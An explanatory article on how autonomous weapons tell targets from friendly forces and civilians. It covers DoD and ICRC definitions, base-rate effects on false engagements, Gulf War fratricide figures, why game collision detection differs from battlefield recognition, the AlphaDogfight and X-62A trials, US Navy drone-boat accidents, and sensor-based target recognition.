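# Target discrimination and friendly fire in autonomous weapons

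## What the weapon must tell apart and what counts as an error

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades and use them mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Since nobody confirms the individual target before the weapon fires, its safety depends heavily on discrimination, the technical ability to tell intended targets from everything else. A weapon that discriminates badly may attack its own side, which soldiers call friendly fire or fratricide. It may also attack civilians or enemy soldiers who have surrendered.

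### Which weapons count as autonomous

Much of the public debate uses the Pentagon's terms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US armed forces, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but the change is smaller than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

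The directive also defines operator-supervised weapons, which are autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and stop an engagement, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has picked. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same core wording as the Pentagon but adds how an attack is triggered. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, sensor readings such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals trigger the attack when they match a generalised target profile, the set of sensed features that the weapon treats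 as a target. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. They differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and the Pentagon excludes from its directive.

Close-in air defence guns, which shoot down missiles just before they reach a ship or base, meet both definitions when they run in automatic mode. The Pentagon classes them as operator-supervised and exempts them from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption applies only when they defend crewed platforms or staffed installations, target objects rather than people, and respond to attacks that could overwhelm the defenders by speed or number.

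Radar-seeking loitering munitions circle over an area until they detect a radar signal, then dive on its source. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, cites the Israeli Harpy as an early example, able to find and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s onward and arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy also fits the ICRC's description, because the operator chooses a kind of signal and an area, and the signal the munition detects determines which radar it hits.

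Camera-guided drones are difficult to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing the radio link, but a person had chosen that target, so the weapon was semi-autonomous. The ICRC likewise does not classify weapons as autonomous if they only lock on to a pre-defined target. Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, as autonomous from search to strike. Some analysts said the same of the Turkish Kargu-2 after its use in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out every step from search to strike without an operator, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision.

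A drone can be autonomous on one mission and semi-autonomous on the next with no change to its hardware. Its mode matters more than its model name for judging discrimination, because the mode determines whether a person or the software identifies targets. This distinction can become unclear during a flight. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, the software is making a judgement that the operator thought he had already made.

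The American wording may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, starting on 5 June according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the update to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That proposal deserves serious attention here because the software that picks the target may run in a command network, away from the munition that hits it.

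### The steps of an engagement

An engagement has six steps: detect, classify, identify, decide, fire, assess. Suppose a drone is searching a road with a camera. In detection, the software separates a patch of the image from the background. Classification gives the patch a type, such as a tank. Identification is much harder, because it has to establish whose tank it is and whether the crew is still fighting. To decide, the system compares its confidence with a firing threshold, the level at which it is allowed to attack. Assessment means checking what the weapon hit.

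Engineers automated these steps piecemeal. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, describes SAGE, an American air defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE's computers turned radar reports into tracks and showed which defences were within range of each track to the operators, who then ordered the attack. Later US weapons automated all the engagement functions.

Where a person can still step in depends on the category:

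- With a semi-autonomous weapon, nothing happens until an operator has selected the target. The software may find, track and identify candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the munition. The operator's choice is then only as good as the picture that the earlier steps put on the screen.
- With an operator-supervised weapon, the person holds a veto. If he does nothing, the weapon fires. He can cancel an attack before the shot and suspend the ones that follow, but he cannot call back a shell.
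- With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, the last human choice is activation: when, where, and against which target profile. After that only built-in limits remain. The Department of Defense requires, for instance, that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the intended time and area either break it off or get further input from an operator.

The ICRC concludes that if nobody intervenes after activation, the commander has to judge the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of operation, before switching it on. In practice, a veto does not remove that burden when the operator has only seconds to use it.

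### Four classes of people and things

A weapon in battle may meet enemy fighters and their equipment, which it is allowed to attack. It may also meet friendly forces, including allies, as well as civilians and civilian objects such as homes, buses and hospitals. Some of the people it meets may be hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and therefore protected from attack.

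These classes are legal and military, and a sensor does not measure them directly. Warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, so recognising the type is nearly enough to classify them. A farm truck is a civilian object until somebody uses it to carry ammunition, and it may look the same before and after. People are even harder to classify, because a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it at the moment of surrender. For these reasons the ICRC considers the use of autonomous weapons against people "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the law, and calls for a treaty ban. US policy contains no such ban. Under that policy, commanders and operators should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security notes that this standard has no agreed definition.

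Discrimination is a measurable property of a machine, whereas distinction is people's legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. People must also verify their targets. A weapon that matches tanks to its target profile without error might still hit a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands, and the law protects people who are surrendering. A commander can also lawfully use a weapon with mediocre discrimination in a stretch of open sea where there is nothing else to hit.

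The Pentagon's term for an error, "unintended engagement", covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and collateral damage beyond acceptable levels. Because that term depends on intention, a more useful one for measuring discrimination is "false engagement", an attack on anything that is not a lawful enemy target, whether or not the commander intended it. If an officer loads a target profile that wrongly includes ambulances, an attack on an ambulance is a false engagement even though it is arguably intended.

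An autonomous weapon must avoid hitting both friendly forces and civilians, but they pose different engineering problems because friendly forces can cooperate. Their army can fit them with IFF (identification friend or foe) transponders, which answer a coded radio challenge. The army can also report their positions and order them out of an area before it activates the weapon, and it knows roughly how many of them there are and what they drive.

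Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems cannot identify most civilians. Airliners carry transponders, but a family in a car does not, and no army can expect it to. Civilians are protected whether or not they identify themselves, and many will not know that a weapon is active nearby. An object that does not reply may therefore be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken radio. Even a perfect IFF system would prevent only attacks on friendly forces mistaken for enemies, not other false engagements such as attacks on civilians.

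### Outcomes and base rates

For each object it meets, the weapon either fires or holds fire, and the object either is a lawful enemy target or is not.

| | Weapon fires | Weapon holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful enemy target** | Correct attack | Missed target |
| **Anything else** | False engagement | Correct restraint |

Failing to engage a real target is also an error. If a ship's close-in gun fails to engage an incoming missile, the missile can hit the ship. The Department of Defense explicitly states that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and that it does not mean never engaging. People must decide how many missed targets to accept to avoid one false engagement, and the answer for a ship under missile attack may not suit a drone over a town.

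Testers usually report two rates from this table: the share of real targets that the weapon attacks, and the share of everything else that it attacks by mistake. A commander wants to know something different, namely how likely it is that the thing the weapon has just fired at was a real target. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(target | fires) = P(fires | target) × P(target) / [P(fires | target) × P(target) + P(fires | non-target) × P(non-target)]

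P(target) is the base rate, the share of lawful targets among all the objects the weapon meets. Suppose a hypothetical weapon meets 1,000 objects and fires at 90 percent of the lawful targets and 2 percent of everything else.

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct attacks | False engagements | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
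| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |

Only the weapon's surroundings differ between rows, yet in the last row more than two attacks in three are false. To bring the share of correct attacks back to 98 percent there, the designers would have to cut the false engagement rate from 2 percent to about 0.02 percent.

This is why a good record in one setting is weak evidence about performance in another. The ICRC observes that most autonomous weapons now in use operate where civilians are absent, or where barriers or other measures keep them out, which makes the base rate very favourable. The same paper reports a trend towards looser limits on targets and places. A weapon that moves from the open sea to a road full of traffic will make more false engagements per correct attack even if its software performs as well as before, and it may well perform worse. One should also ask for the bottom row of the outcome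 table class by class, because a low average can hide a high rate of attacks on the wounded if the test contained few of them.

### How often people hit their own side

Soldiers also make these mistakes without autonomous weapons, and the best-known figure comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Deseret News reported from a Pentagon briefing that 35 of the 148 Americans killed in action, or 24 percent, died from American fire. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* gives 23 percent, which is the same fraction rounded down.

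Friendly fire's share of American deaths in the Gulf War depends on which deaths are counted. *Combat Identification Systems* (2001), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts it at about 24 percent of "U.S. fatalities", but that is true only of deaths in action. A published letter, *Epidemiological characteristics of U.S. fatalities during Desert Storm*, counts 374 American deaths from August 1990 to May 1991, including those outside combat, and friendly fire caused 9 percent of these. It also accounted for 72 of the 467 wounded, or 15 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *The Particular Pain of ‘Friendly Fire’* (1991) reports that American forces also killed nine British soldiers, who are not included in any of these figures.

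Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* cites a 1982 Army study by Charles Shrader that put the historical rate of friendly fire below 2 percent of all battle casualties, compared with 17 percent of the killed and wounded in the 1991 Gulf War. For *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, Army colonel Kenneth Steinweg reviewed medical records from most of the 20th century's conflicts and found a rate of 10 to 15 percent, which would make the Gulf War less unusual. Steinweg's range seems more believable because the Gulf count itself rose after investigation. The Pentagon first reported 11 deaths in six incidents, then 35 deaths in 28 incidents after investigators looked for the chemical traces that American munitions leave behind. Earlier wars rarely had that kind of assessment, so armies would have tended to attribute friendly fire casualties to the enemy.

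The 24 percent figure is seriously limited as a baseline for machines because it is friendly fire's share of all American deaths in action, not an error rate. It therefore depends on how many Americans the enemy killed. If Iraqi forces had killed twice as many, the same 35 deaths would have made up 13 percent, even with American gunners no more careful than before. Calculating a rate comparable to a weapon's false engagement rate would require the number of friendly vehicles and soldiers that American crews had in their sights and did not fire on, which the casualty counts do not include. The counts also leave out civilians. The figure does show that trained people, deciding for themselves when to fire, caused a substantial part of their own side's losses.

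It also matters which step went wrong. On 17 February 1991 an American Apache helicopter attacked American vehicles. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) attributes the attack primarily to human error by the battalion commander, who misread a grid coordinate on his navigation system and misidentified the location of the target vehicles. Software that was better at recognising the vehicles' shape would not, by itself, have caught this mistake about their location.

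## Why collision detection in games does not solve target discrimination

The Apache attack resulted from an error about location, and computers handle locations well. A video game with two teams of soldiers calculates many times a second whether a shot has hit a friend or an enemy, and it almost never gets this wrong. A reader could reasonably ask why a far more expensive weapon cannot do the same.

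Collision detection computes whether two shapes with known positions touch or will touch. A game uses it to determine what a shot hits, then identifies the victim's side separately by reading a label stored beforehand. Weapon designers can reuse most of the geometry, but a battlefield has no stored labels to read.

### How a game registers friendly fire

A game keeps a list of every object's position, direction, speed and shape. Many games update this list 60 times a second, and after each update the program checks which objects touch. Comparing every pair quickly takes a lot of computation as objects are added, since a world of 1,000 objects contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Programmers therefore split the work into a broad phase, which uses fast tests to discard pairs that are too far apart to touch, and a narrow phase, which tests the few remaining pairs exactly.

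For the broad phase, the program wraps each object in an axis-aligned bounding box, the smallest box that contains the object and has its edges parallel to the coordinate axes. Such a box amounts to one interval on each axis. Boxes A and B overlap on the x axis if

A's minimum x ≤ B's maximum x, and B's minimum x ≤ A's maximum x

and the boxes themselves overlap only if the same holds on every axis. Suppose that, seen from above, a truck covers 0 to 6 m on the x axis and 0 to 3 m on the y axis, while a tank covers 5 to 12 m on x and 8 to 12 m on y. The x intervals overlap between 5 and 6 m, but the y intervals do not overlap at all. The vehicles cannot be touching, and the program drops the pair.

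Running even this test on all 499,500 pairs would be wasteful. A method called sweep and prune sorts the ends of the intervals along an axis, so the program only compares objects whose intervals overlap on that axis. Objects move very little between updates, so the list stays almost sorted and takes little work to re-sort. Another method nests the boxes in a tree. One large box might hold everything inside a building, and if a shot misses that box, the program skips its contents.

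Two boxes can overlap while the objects inside them do not, for instance when a slanted gun barrel leaves most of its box empty. The narrow phase therefore checks the objects' actual shapes. Two spheres touch if the distance between their centres is no more than the sum of their radii. For other convex shapes, meaning those without dents, the narrow phase looks for a line on which the shadows of the two shapes don't overlap, which would show that there is a gap between them. If no such line exists, the shapes touch. Programmers usually break a shape that isn't convex, such as a tank with its turret, into several that are.

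A bullet travelling at 900 m/s covers 15 m between two updates, so it could pass a wall without overlapping it at either update. Many games therefore use ray casting for bullets, drawing a straight line from the muzzle and finding the first object along it. The interval test also works for this line. For each axis, the program calculates where the line enters and leaves the box's interval, and the line hits the box if the last entry comes no later than the first exit.

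A shot follows a straight line from a muzzle at (0, 0), rising 0.1 m in y for every metre in x. A box covers 50 to 54 m on x and 4 to 7 m on y. The line is within the box's x interval from x = 50 to x = 54, and within its y interval from x = 40 to x = 70. The last entry, at x = 50, comes before the first exit, at x = 54, so the shot hits. If the box moves 2 m along y, to cover 6 to 9 m, the line enters the y interval at x = 60, after it has left the x interval, so the shot misses.

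The ray cast identifies the object it hit without using teams. That object's record includes a team label, such as "blue", which the program wrote when the player joined. The program compares this label with the shooter's. If they match, the hit counts as friendly fire, and the game's rules determine whether the victim takes damage. Fog and camouflage cannot affect this check because it uses no visual information. A player in a stolen enemy uniform may fool other players, but his record still has his own team's label.

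The game can also afford to check the label after the shot and cancel the damage. A weapon needs the answer before it fires.

### What the game stores and a weapon has to estimate

The game's list is its ground truth, the actual state of the world, which a simulation stores and a sensor can only estimate. A weapon on a battlefield has much less to work with:

| | In the game | On the battlefield |
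|---|---|---|
| **Positions** | Exact at every update | Estimates from sensors or reports, with errors and delays |
| **Shapes** | Exact, including hidden parts | Whatever faces the sensor, perhaps under a net or behind a wall |
| **List of objects** | Complete | Only what a sensor has detected or somebody has reported |
| **Side** | A true label on each object | An inference from appearance, behaviour, signals and reports |

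Better sensors bring a weapon's estimates of position and shape closer to the exact values a game engine holds. They help less with listing every object present, because a camera above a house will not show the family in the cellar, however sharp its picture. Sensors also do not measure allegiance, so improving them does not supply the missing team label. A transponder is the closest real-world equivalent, but only cooperating forces carry the right one. Most game labels also have no category for a soldier who surrenders.

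Some military research has started from the same assumption as games. *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) describes the "ethical governor", software that the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed in a three-year project for the US Army. In Arkin's simulations, the governor barred a drone from dropping a 500-pound bomb within 2,000 feet of noncombatants unless the target was critical. It allowed Hellfire missiles as close as 20 feet and machine-gun fire as close as one foot. It barred an attack on enemy fighters at a funeral because no weapon or firing position would have kept civilians safe and left the cemetery undamaged.

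These checks are sensible, but the version Anderson describes assumed that the robot could already discriminate. If the recognition software had labelled a group of mourners as fighters, the governor would have measured its safety distances from the wrong people and might have approved the strike. Arkin called the work too rudimentary for field tests and estimated that a working governor was at least ten years away.

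Games can help with recognition by supplying training images. Automatic target recognition software, which finds and classifies objects in sensor data, usually learns from many labelled pictures, and pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. A game engine can draw the same tank from every angle and in any weather. Because the engine stores the scene, it can also label each picture with the tank's exact outline and model name, so people don't have to do it by hand.

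The recogniser has those labels only during training. In the field it receives only pixels, which differ from the rendered ones. Real tanks carry mud, damage and stowed equipment, and real cameras add blur and noise that the engine may reproduce poorly. A recogniser can learn to rely on quirks of the rendering, which makes it less accurate on real images. This difference between training data and conditions of use is called domain shift.

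The drop in accuracy from rendered to real images depends on the object, the sensor and the quality of the rendering, so no general correction can convert a score on one into a score on the other. Somebody judging a weapon should ask for the recogniser's results on real images that its developers kept out of training. It also helps to compare them with the results of a recogniser trained on real images and given the same test, which shows whether the rendered images were a good substitute. Even a perfect score would not show that the recogniser can tell friend from enemy when both armies drive the same model of tank. The game engine can label one tank "enemy", but if the two look identical, the recogniser cannot learn the difference from the image.

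### Closest approach with uncertain positions

Outside games, collision avoidance often comes down to predicting how close two moving objects will pass. Let r be the position of one drone relative to another, and v its relative velocity. If neither drone turns or changes speed, the relative position after t seconds is r + vt, and its length is smallest at

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

where the dot product r · v multiplies the matching components and adds the results. A negative answer means that the drones are already moving apart.

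If the relative position of two drones is r = (100, 10) m and their relative velocity is v = (−20, 0) m/s, then r · v = 100 × (−20) + 10 × 0 = −2,000 and v · v = 400, so they are closest at t = 5 s. Their relative position is then (0, 10) m, so they pass 10 m apart. In a game the calculation would end there, and two small drones would miss each other.

Real drones estimate their positions. Suppose the error in their relative position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 m in each direction, which is about right if each drone's own position is uncertain by 3.5 m. An error along the line of travel only makes the drones pass slightly earlier or later. An error e across it changes the passing distance from 10 m to |10 + e| m. If the operator wants the drones to stay at least 5 m apart, they come too close when e is between −15 and −5 m, which is one to three standard deviations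 below zero. The probability of this is about 16 percent.

| Standard deviation of the relative position | Chance of passing within 5 m |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0% |
| 2 m | 0.6% |
| 5 m | 16% |
| 10 m | 24% |
| 50 m | 8% |

The drones are no safer in the last row, even though the calculated risk is lower. With a position error that large, the other drone could be almost anywhere nearby, so only a small part of the probability falls within any particular 5 m. A low calculated risk can therefore come from a poor sensor, and it should always be read alongside the position error.

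An error in velocity causes a position error that grows with time. If the sideways velocity is also uncertain by 1 m/s, that adds another 5 m of uncertainty after five seconds. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 7.1 m, and the chance of passing within 5 m rises from 16 to roughly 22 percent. The designers must choose the level of risk at which a drone should turn away. If they set it very low, a swarm may spend much of its flight dodging.

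This calculation uses only positions, velocities and their errors. If an enemy drone flew the same path in place of the friendly one, the answer would still be 16 percent. The geometry that an avoidance system uses to miss an object can also guide a missile into it.

Position errors can make identification worse. Suppose a drone's camera locates a vehicle with an error of 5 m, and a friendly truck reports a position 10 m away. The camera may be showing the truck or another vehicle parked beside it. If the software wrongly treats the two as the same vehicle, it attaches the truck's genuine report to the other vehicle.

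### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

The best-known contest between combat software and a human pilot took place under game conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one dogfights. DARPA's release *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none.

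*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second in the trials and also beat an Air Force pilot 5–0. The simulation gave each agent the other aircraft's position, velocity, attitude (the way it was pointing) and remaining health, without sensor noise, so the agents did not have to find their opponent. They could act on this information 50 times per simulated second.

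They did not fire anything either. An agent scored damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone with a 2-degree opening in front of its nose. The damage rate fell linearly from 1 per second at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. Like a ray cast, this test is purely geometric, so a human or a program can be very good at getting into that position without being able to tell an F-16 from an airliner.

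Each fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials contained one other aircraft, and it was always the enemy. The base rate of lawful targets was 100 percent, so an agent that attacked everything it met would have made no false engagements. The human pilot did not have to identify anything either. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organised the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that they gave him a virtual reality display intended to match the information the agent received. It showed the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, and an enlarged stick figure of the enemy aircraft. This made the contest a fairer test of manoeuvring, but it meant that neither side's perception was tested.

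People involved in the trials acknowledged these limits. Aviation Today (2020) reports that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the winning agent's aim "superhuman", but cautioned that perfect information about both aircraft is never available in actual war. DARPA's programme manager spoke of a "limited environment". Pope and colleagues left imperfect and estimated information to future work, along with domain randomisation, which varies the simulation during training so that an agent does not depend on the details of any one version.

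The agents also relied on ground truth to learn. Several of them used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. DeMay and colleagues considered dogfighting well suited to this because the simulation ran much faster than real time and had fixed rules that translated easily into rewards. The simulation also produced a true score at the end of every fight. To learn discrimination the same way, software would need feedback after each attack on whether it had hit an enemy, and in combat that feedback may be late, wrong or missing.

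DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. According to Defense News (2024), it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with two pilots aboard who monitored the systems and never had to take over. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

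The X-62A flew against a real opponent but did not have to find it. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told The War Zone and other outlets that both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions and movements over a data link. A real enemy would not transmit its position to the aircraft attacking it. Hefron added that the data was noisier than a simulation's. That made the flights a harder test than AlphaDogfight, and Colonel James Valpiani of the Air Force Test Pilot School, who declined to say who won, said his team had found many differences from the simulations.

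The War Zone also explains that sensing is difficult in a dogfight because a radar in the nose covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and a flat camera image does not directly give distance or closing speed. When friendly and enemy fighters are very close together, their tracks from outside sensors can merge. Once the tracks separate again, a correct label may end up on the wrong aircraft.

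Tests in April 2026 closed part of the gap. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that AI agents intercepted a T-38 training jet using data from the X-62A's infrared search and track pod, a sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) presents this as a move from simulated target data to live data from a sensor on the aircraft.

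Accounts differ on how large a step this was. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a test wing spokesman says the AI locked on to the targets itself, whereas human operators had done so in the earlier dogfights. Hefron had described a data link for those flights. They may have used both, and on either account the software had help locating its opponent.

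The 2026 tests are good evidence that software can track an aircraft with a real sensor and steer towards it, but much weaker evidence about discrimination. The published accounts mention the T-38 as the target and no aircraft that the agent was supposed to leave alone, so they give no basis for calculating a false engagement rate. They also give the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. A radar would again improve the geometry of the intercept, by supplying the distance and closing speed that a heat sensor measures poorly.

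### The Navy's drone boats

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 show that machines on the same side can have trouble even with the geometric problem of avoiding each other. David Jeans of Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled during a test off the California coast in July. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat struck it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the stationary boat drifts while the other approaches at high speed.

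A stationary object with a known position is about the easiest case for the closest-approach calculation. But the reports do not establish whether the second boat failed to detect the first or its software detected the danger and failed to act. Jeans cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed both software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, a better collision algorithm might not have helped, because even a correct warning can't prevent a collision unless it reaches the throttle and rudder.

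The other accident happened some weeks earlier. A support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. Avoidance software would have helped little, since the two boats were tied together and the fault was that the drone's engine was running when it should not have been.

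The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, too confidently attributes both accidents to AI malfunctions. Its summary is AI-generated and leaves out the human error that Reuters' source mentioned. The Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters. No machine mistook a friendly boat for an enemy in either accident, so neither should be counted as a failure of target discrimination.

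### What better collision avoidance can fix

Collision avoidance does not require identifying which side an object is on. A drone should keep clear of friendly drones, trees and airliners alike, so its software can apply one rule to everything it detects. A weapon has to hit some objects and spare others, so its software must classify what it detects.

Better collision avoidance can reduce accidents in which drones hit each other or friendly vehicles. Friendly machines can make avoidance much easier by broadcasting their positions, following agreed rules about which one gives way, and stopping safely when they lose contact. Engineers can also test avoidance thoroughly, because they can put instruments on both machines and measure how close they came.

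The same geometry can prevent some friendly fire. Before shooting, a weapon can check whether any reported friendly position lies on its line of fire or within the blast radius of its warhead. This check is a ray cast against a list of friendly positions, and it might stop an attack even when the recognition software has misclassified the vehicle in view. Its value depends on how complete and recent the list is. A truck driving at 10 m/s that last reported 30 seconds ago may be 300 m from its listed position. The list also omits civilians and any friendly soldiers whose positions nobody has entered.

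Anderson describes a case of this last kind. In August 2007 the crew of an American Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, saw four men on a hilltop in eastern Afghanistan at two in the morning. The men were well placed to ambush an American raiding party due within hours, and nobody had reported coalition soldiers on the hill. The crew concluded that they were insurgents and began the ten-minute launch sequence for a laser-guided missile.

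Their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never known the Taliban to do in such small groups. Commanders on the ground checked with their units once more, and Sullivan watched one of the figures pick up a portable phone. The men were American soldiers, and he stopped the strike with minutes to spare. The crew had known exactly where the men were, but a check against reported friendly positions would still have cleared the launch.

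## Recognising vehicles and equipment from sensor data

From the air at night, it can be hard to tell which side people on the ground belong to. A tank is easier for software to recognise because it has a fixed shape, a hot engine and a steel hull that reflects radar. Automatic target recognition can identify a vehicle's type more than 90% of the time when conditions are close to those in its training images. In one recent test, however, the accuracy of a network that had performed this well fell below 25% when the scene changed, so an accuracy figure means little without the test conditions.

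### What the sensors measure

Weapons mainly use four kinds of sensor to find vehicles and equipment:

| Sensor | What it measures | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera** | Light reflected from surfaces | Darkness, cloud, smoke, camouflage |
| **Thermal infrared camera** | Heat given off by surfaces | Cloud; contrast that changes with weather and time of day |
| **Imaging radar** | Echoes of the radar's own radio pulses | An image that changes sharply with viewing angle |
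| **Radio-emission sensor** | Signals that the target itself transmits | No signal when the transmitter is off |

The camera is the only one of the four sensors that reliably shows painted markings. A thermal camera works in the dark, but a tank parked overnight may be nearly the same temperature as the cool ground, while one that has just been driven stands out. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared images depend less on visible light but still vary substantially within and between collections of drone footage.

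The usual imaging radar is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image. It works at night and through cloud. The image consists mostly of bright points where metal corners reflect the pulse straight back, so it looks little like a photograph. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, the points move. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes these images as highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle.

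A radio-emission sensor detects signals rather than forming an image. It measures each signal's frequency, pulse length, pulse spacing and direction of arrival, and software compares these with a library of known transmitters.

Combining two sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a radar each miss 20 percent of tanks, and the misses are independent, only 4 percent of tanks escape both. Thick cloud blocks both ordinary and thermal cameras, so a weapon that carries those two may lose both at once.

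### How much detail recognition needs

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, measured how much detail people need to interpret an image of a military vehicle. He compared vehicles with patterns of black and white bars and counted how many pairs of bars, called cycles, an observer could just make out across the vehicle's smallest dimension. A digital image needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the dark bar and one for the light.

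The last column below applies Johnson's figures to a tank 2.3 m high and a hypothetical camera whose pixels each cover 10 cm at 1 km.

| Task | Cycles | Pixels | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** something is there | 1.0 | 2 | 11.5 km |
| **Orientation:** which way it points | 1.4 | 3 | 8.2 km |
| **Recognition:** a tank, not a truck | 4.0 | 8 | 2.9 km |
| **Identification:** a T-72, not a Leopard 2 | 6.4 | 13 | 1.8 km |

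At each of these distances, an observer succeeds only half the time. In the Army's later models, a success rate of about 95 percent requires twice as many cycles, which reduces the identification range to 0.9 km. The camera can therefore detect a tank more than ten times farther away than an observer can reliably identify its model. A manufacturer that quotes only a detection range omits the identification range, which matters most for discrimination.

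Johnson's "identification" means naming the model, which falls under classification in the six steps of an engagement and does not establish whose tank it is. His figures describe people looking at a display in good conditions, so haze and vibration shorten the distances. The figures do not apply to SAR, whose resolution does not fall with distance in the same way.

Software can also throw away detail the camera captured. Many detectors shrink each frame to 640 by 640 pixels before analysing it. If the original frame is 3,840 pixels wide, a tank 13 pixels across shrinks to about 2. Developers can avoid this by cutting the frame into tiles and analysing each one at full resolution, but that takes more computing time, which a small drone may not have.

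### From an image to boxes, labels and scores

A detector is usually a neural network that has learned from images in which people drew a box around every object and named it. It handles a new image in four steps:

1. The software scales the image to the size that the network expects.
2. Successive layers of the network turn the pixels into features, at first simple ones such as edges and later combinations that correspond to wheels or a turret.
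3. For many places in the image, the network produces a box, given by four numbers, and a score for each type of object it knows.
4. The software drops boxes whose scores fall below a cut-off, and where several boxes cover the same object it keeps the one with the highest score.

The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which dates from 2016, made object detection fast enough for live video by doing the whole task in a single network. A newer family, DETR, relates distant parts of the image to each other and produces one box per object, so it does not need to remove duplicate boxes.

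Testers compare each box the detector draws with one drawn by a person. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and often count a detection as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5. The same position error lowers this ratio more for small objects than for large ones. If a 20-by-20-pixel box is off by 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the ratio is 0.39 and the detection counts as wrong. The same error on a 100-by-100-pixel box gives 0.82.

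Two rates then summarise the outcome:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

Suppose some footage contains 100 tanks and the detector draws 120 boxes labelled "tank", of which 80 are correct. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 67 percent. A higher cut-off might leave 70 boxes, 60 of them correct. Precision would then rise to 86 percent and recall would fall to 60 percent. Precision also falls when real targets become rarer, for the same reason that the share of correct attacks fell in the earlier example of 1,000 objects.

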